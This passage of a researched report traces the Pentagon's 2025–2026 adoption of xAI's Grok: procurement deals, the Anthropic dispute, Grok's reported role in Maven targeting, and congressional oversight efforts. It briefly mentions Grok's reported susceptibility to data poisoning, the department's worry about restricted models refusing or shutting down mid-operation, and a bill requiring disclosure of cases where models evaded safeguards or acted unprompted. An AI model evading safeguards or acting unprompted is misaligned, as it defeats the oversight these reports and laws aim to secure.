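No public reply to either letter has appeared. A Pentagon spokesperson, when asked whether Hegseth would respond to Warren, told DefenseScoop only that "the department responds directly to the author". The department may therefore have replied privately, but Warren mentioned no reply when she wrote again in March 2026, and she was still asking about testing and Musk's contacts with the department. In July 2026, writing about newer agreements, Warren (2026) complained of the department's "continued refusal to provide Congress or the public with answers".

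The department listed the award in its July 14 contract notice, so DefenseScoop went too far when it reported in September 2025 that no contracting records for the four deals were online. But the notice does not include the department's reasons for picking xAI.

### The General Services Administration's deal for Grok

GSA faced a similar choice that summer and explained more fully how it had decided. In August, while it still had no deal with xAI, it said that it was considering all AI companies "equally" and that a model's absence from its offerings was not a final decision.

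In September, GSA (2025) announced its 42-cent agreement with xAI, calling Grok the last frontier model to join its AI offerings. The deal also covered a cheaper version, Grok 4 Fast, and xAI promised to provide engineers to help agencies set up the models. GSA's deals with OpenAI and Anthropic cost a dollar per agency, so xAI was competing with products already almost free.

In FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*, a GSA official described the safety testing. The agency's AI safety team, working with data scientists, had examined Grok 3 and Grok 4. The team tried to reproduce the reported problems, tested for systematic bias and looked for the root cause. It then gave its results to the office of the chief data officer, which decided that agencies could use Grok 4 within the safety team's guidelines. The official said monitoring would continue.

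This is much closer to what the House members had asked of the Pentagon, but it comes from one unnamed official, who did not tell FedScoop whether the team had reproduced the problems or what the guidelines required. If xAI was right that outdated instructions and hostile threads on X had set off the posts, a team that tested the models without those instructions and threads could have found nothing wrong and learned little about the failure.

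More than 30 advocacy groups opposed federal use of Grok in a letter to the White House's Office of Management and Budget. They argued that using Grok conflicted with the administration's own effort to keep "ideological bias" out of the AI that agencies buy. When GSA announced the deal, Grok was still not available on USAi, the agency's platform for evaluating models, although its main competitors were.

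The term most relevant to the Pentagon was an "upgrade path" to versions of Grok aligned with the department's Impact Level security ratings. GSA's approval could not replace the department's own authorization. Civilian officials also still had doubts, and by early 2026 GSA was one of the agencies reported to have raised concerns about Grok's safety.

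## Grok's move into military systems in 2026 and Congress's further questions

In 2025 the Defense Department had promised its critics that it would assess the risks during prototyping and that no model would run on a network without authorization. In January 2026 it set out to speed up authorization.

### The January strategy

An AI strategy dated January 9 set a target of getting the newest models to the department within 30 days of their public release. It also called for authorizing, evaluating and certifying AI systems faster. A "barrier removal" team could waive any requirement not set by statute. Inside Government Contracts, a blog by lawyers who advise federal contractors, describes these measures.

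The strategy also redefined "responsible AI" to mean models with no "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with their answers and no supplier limits on use beyond those in the law. Future contracts would permit "any lawful use". Hegseth said in a speech on January 12, "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars."

Some of the time saved would not necessarily reduce safety, since part of the plan was for one office to accept another's authorization instead of repeating the review. But 30 days is very little for the testing that Shanahan and Khlaaf had asked for, especially when a developer publishes no safety report. Meanwhile, Congress had used the defense authorization act for 2026 to require security standards for certain AI systems, scaled to their risk, and a framework for applying ethical principles when the department buys models. The lawyers expected the department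 to favor speed in meeting these requirements.

### The February agreement and the warnings about Grok

In February the department and xAI agreed to use Grok in classified systems. Axios reported the agreement on February 23, but neither side has published it. The Intercept describes the Pentagon's classified deals of early 2026 as attempts to expand the 2025 prototype contracts.

Four days later, The Wall Street Journal reported that people in several agencies had warned about Grok. Warren (2026) quoted the report at length in a letter to Hegseth on March 15. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence and helps protect classified systems, had found security concerns particular to Grok in a classified review. People who had reviewed the model in a government setting said it was more susceptible than others to "data poisoning", in which manipulated or inaccurate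 data corrupts the data sets a model depends on. The General Services Administration also had concerns. The Pentagon's chief of responsible AI had circulated memos about Grok's safety, then stepped down, partly because he felt safety had become "an afterthought".

Critics had nothing this specific in 2025. The department had defended the xAI award by saying that other companies' models also went wrong, but reviewers who compared them thought Grok was worse. The warning also came from within the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. All of this reached the public through one newspaper, and outsiders cannot read the NSA's review. It is not publicly known whether the NSA finished the review before the department made its agreement, or whether xAI fixed anything afterwards.

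In January, the public version of Grok flooded X with sexual images. Researchers estimated that it produced more than three million, including over 23,000 of children. State attorneys general and allied governments opened investigations. In February, a coalition of advocacy groups sent the White House budget office its third letter against federal use of Grok, citing "persistent and escalating failures".

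The image scandal is better evidence about xAI as a company than about how Grok would perform in government work. Generating images for X users has little in common with summarizing intelligence reports, and a government version might not offer image generation at all. But xAI had added monitoring and pre-release checks after the July 2025 posts, and half a year later its public bot was again producing harmful material on a large scale. The Pentagon agreed to bring Grok into classified systems a month after that.

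### Anthropic's refusal and OpenAI's amendment

The Pentagon needed another model for classified work because its talks with Anthropic, until then its main supplier for that work, were failing. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On February 24 Hegseth gave chief executive Dario Amodei three days to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused, saying that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. The department argued that it must be free to use its software for every lawful purpose, and that a restricted model might stop working during an operation. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's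 products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. On March 6 the department ordered the company's products removed within 180 days.

The courts have split over the two designations. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck one down on August 27 as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views. She called the government's record "slim" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She also found it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage while they kept pursuing work with Anthropic, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported. The federal appeals court in Washington, which hears challenges under the other law, refused in April to suspend the second designation and upheld it by two votes to one on September 25. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's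 blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority accepted Hegseth's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the second designation remains in force in the meantime. On November 20, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to rehear it.

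OpenAI signed an agreement for classified networks on February 27, the day Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic expired. The disputed version of its amended contract, with the clause on "minimal refusal rates", called for "OpenAI Mission Models" designed for national security work. The Pentagon says the phrase appears in no active contract with the company. The February 27 document has a section under the same heading, but the government redacted all of its text, so outsiders cannot check the wording. OpenAI says it secured limits on autonomous killing and on spying on Americans. The Intercept reads the deal as still permitting any use the government considers legal.

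### The May agreements

On May 1 the department announced agreements with eight companies to use their technology on classified networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. The companies were SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX had already absorbed xAI, so its agreement covered Grok. The companies accepted "lawful operational use" of their technology.

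As proof that its adoption of AI was going well, the department said more than 1.3 million employees had written tens of millions of prompts in five months. Those numbers don't measure how well the AI works. They also appear to come from GenAI.mil, the department's internal portal, which had opened five months earlier and did not yet offer Grok.

### Grok and the strikes on Iran

Grok's military use came up in a lawsuit over air pollution. In April the civil rights organization NAACP sued xAI and an affiliate, MZX Tech, over 27 gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, which it said the companies were running without the required permits. The turbines power the data centers behind Grok. On June 15 the Justice Department moved to dismiss the case, arguing that it threatened national security, and attached a sworn statement by Cameron Stanley, the head of CDAO.

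Stanley said the department relies on a "Grok Gov Model" derived from xAI's commercial products. *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the model runs in the Maven Smart System, the military's AI-assisted targeting and data platform, where it supports "targeting, intelligence, readiness, and recruitment". Stanley warned that if xAI lost the power it needs to train new versions, the department would find it harder to keep pace with adversaries.

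He gave the war with Iran as his example. He said Maven had allowed American forces to use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours, according to the AFP report in Space War's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*. He then praised the "greatly increased operational efficiency" that the Grok model had brought. News reports generally took him to mean that Grok had helped hit those targets. He gave Grok credit for the speed but did not explain what it had done. It might have proposed targets, or it might have summarized reports for people who did. Other senior officials have said that Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose weapons, according to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, but they were also describing the whole system rather than Grok's part in it.

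The dates make the claim harder to assess. The war began on February 28, five days after Axios reported the agreement on classified use. Maven had originally run on Anthropic's Claude, which was still in service. Logos Press' *Anthropic's Claude used in US operation "Epic Fury"* cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude to identify targets and simulate combat during the operation. Spill pointed out that Stanley's testimony gives no date for Grok's deployment. Terrill places the 96 hours at the start of the war. If that is right, either xAI had Grok working in Maven before the reported agreement or within days of it, or Stanley credited Grok with results to which Claude had contributed a good deal.

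Stanley made his statement under oath, which is a reason to believe that Grok was running in Maven by June and that its uses there included targeting. The statement is weaker evidence of how much Grok contributed, because the government wanted to keep the power plant running and had a stronger case the more the military seemed to depend on xAI.

The statement is also the best public evidence of Grok's authorization for classified work. According to The Debrief, Stanley described xAI as one of just three providers equipped for "mission-critical operations" on both Secret and Top-Secret networks, and said that initial certification takes enormous resources. This implies that Grok had passed certification at both levels. But such certification mostly concerns security, and press accounts of the statement don't mention any results from tests of Grok's accuracy or any response to the NSA's concerns.

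xAI later went further than Stanley had. In a brief to a federal appeals court on October 12, it wrote that the military "relies on Grok for targeting operations" in a conflict it did not name. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026) notes that the company cited declarations already filed in the lower court. The brief therefore adds little evidence, and xAI was using it to ask for a pause in the same lawsuit.

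### Grok on GenAI.mil

When the department opened GenAI.mil in December 2025, with Google's Gemini as the only model, officials said that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow. The dispute with Anthropic kept Claude out. Grok and ChatGPT became available on August 31, 2026, with Grok listed under the supplier name Starshield AI. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that both had clearance for sensitive but unclassified data (Impact Level 5).

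About 1.7 million of the department's 3 million staff were using the portal by then. The Pentagon gave modest examples of uses for Grok: market research for purchasing officials and supply-chain management for logisticians (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*).

The department began using Grok for classified operations in Maven without first gaining experience with it in office work of this kind on GenAI.mil. The head of CDAO had already sworn that Grok was supporting targeting by the time a logistician could ask it about spare parts. The order may have a practical explanation, since Maven already had a place for a language model and the department was in a hurry to replace Claude.

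Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, offered one comparison of the models in use on September 10. He told reporters that people working in Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok "way faster than both of them". He also said that the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified work off Anthropic, including everything in Maven (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The 180-day limit had passed a week earlier. Michael thought that relying on a single model had been a mistake whatever the merits of the dispute, because the leading company changes so often. That is a good argument for having several suppliers. But speed is a poor measure of a model that helps choose targets, and Michael gave no figures for errors.

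### What Congress asked in 2026

In a letter on March 15, Senator Warren asked ten questions about Grok in classified systems and requested answers by March 30. She also requested a copy of the February agreement and the department's communications with Musk and xAI about it. She asked what would stop Grok from leaking military information, noting that hundreds of thousands of private Grok conversations had appeared in Google's search results in 2025. That kind of leak is unlikely on a network cut off from the internet, though a model could still show classified material to users who lack permission to see it.

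Other questions were more directly about the 2025 promise. One was whether the department had required xAI to address the concerns of the NSA, the GSA and the former chief of responsible AI. Another was whether it had put Grok through the testing and evaluation typical of other military purchases. A third was whether it planned to use Grok in critical operational systems and, if so, what would keep the model from contributing to "erroneous targeting decisions".

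No public reply is known. Three months later, Stanley answered part of the last question when he told a court that Grok supported targeting. He was helping to defend xAI's power supply and did not describe the safeguards Warren had asked about.

In her letter of July 6, Warren (2026) requested the full text of the eight agreements of May 1 and asked how they differed from xAI's February terms. She also asked whether the department used AI at any stage of choosing targets, how it checked the accuracy of the AI's output, and what tests it ran to compare different companies' models on the same task. Such tests would have produced the comparison missing since the summer of 2025. She set a deadline of July 20, and again no public reply is known.

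Warren complained in the July letter that the department had given no details of the contracts beyond "lawful operational use", despite earlier requests from Congress. The request she cited was a March 23 letter about Anthropic's designation, not the one about Grok, so her complaint is only indirect evidence that the Grok questions went unanswered.

In October two members of the Senate proposed a law instead of asking more questions. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, put forward the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, described the main duties it would place on companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more:

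- They would tell the department about their security practices, who has access to their models' weights and training, and any past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without being prompted.
- They would certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate and complete.
- They would report national security incidents, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours, and serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behavior within seven days.

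The department would have 180 days to write the regulations. Banks stressed the risk of theft by foreign adversaries and threats from insiders. Gillibrand said the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails".

The rule on access to weights and training would address House Democrats' July 2025 question about who could alter the government's version of Grok. But the companies would be reporting on themselves, the same weakness Khlaaf saw in the risk forecasts they had promised under their first contracts. xAI's 2025 contract might not meet the $100 million threshold, depending on whether the regulations use its ceiling or its guaranteed minimum. Unless both houses pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

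The last request of the year came on October 29, when Jamie Raskin, who had signed the July 2025 letter about Grok, and Robert Garcia asked President Trump for a closed-door briefing by November 11. They cited reports that Trump had "spent hours" talking to Grok in the Oval Office in December 2025, with Musk present, and had asked it how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of President Nicolás Maduro. They wanted to know about the White House's contracts with AI suppliers, its cybersecurity safeguards, its rules for keeping records of AI conversations and any past incidents (Wilkinson, 2026, *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*).

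The two also raised military uses of AI, citing the American strike on an Iranian elementary school, which killed 123 children, and a near miss in which the military prepared to intercept a ship it had misidentified. They said the second error could have started a war with China. On the school strike, they referred to "an AI chatbot" without naming Grok. Raskin and Garcia are the ranking minority members of the House Judiciary and Oversight committees, so they could not issue subpoenas themselves. They asked for a private briefing, so any answer might not have become public.
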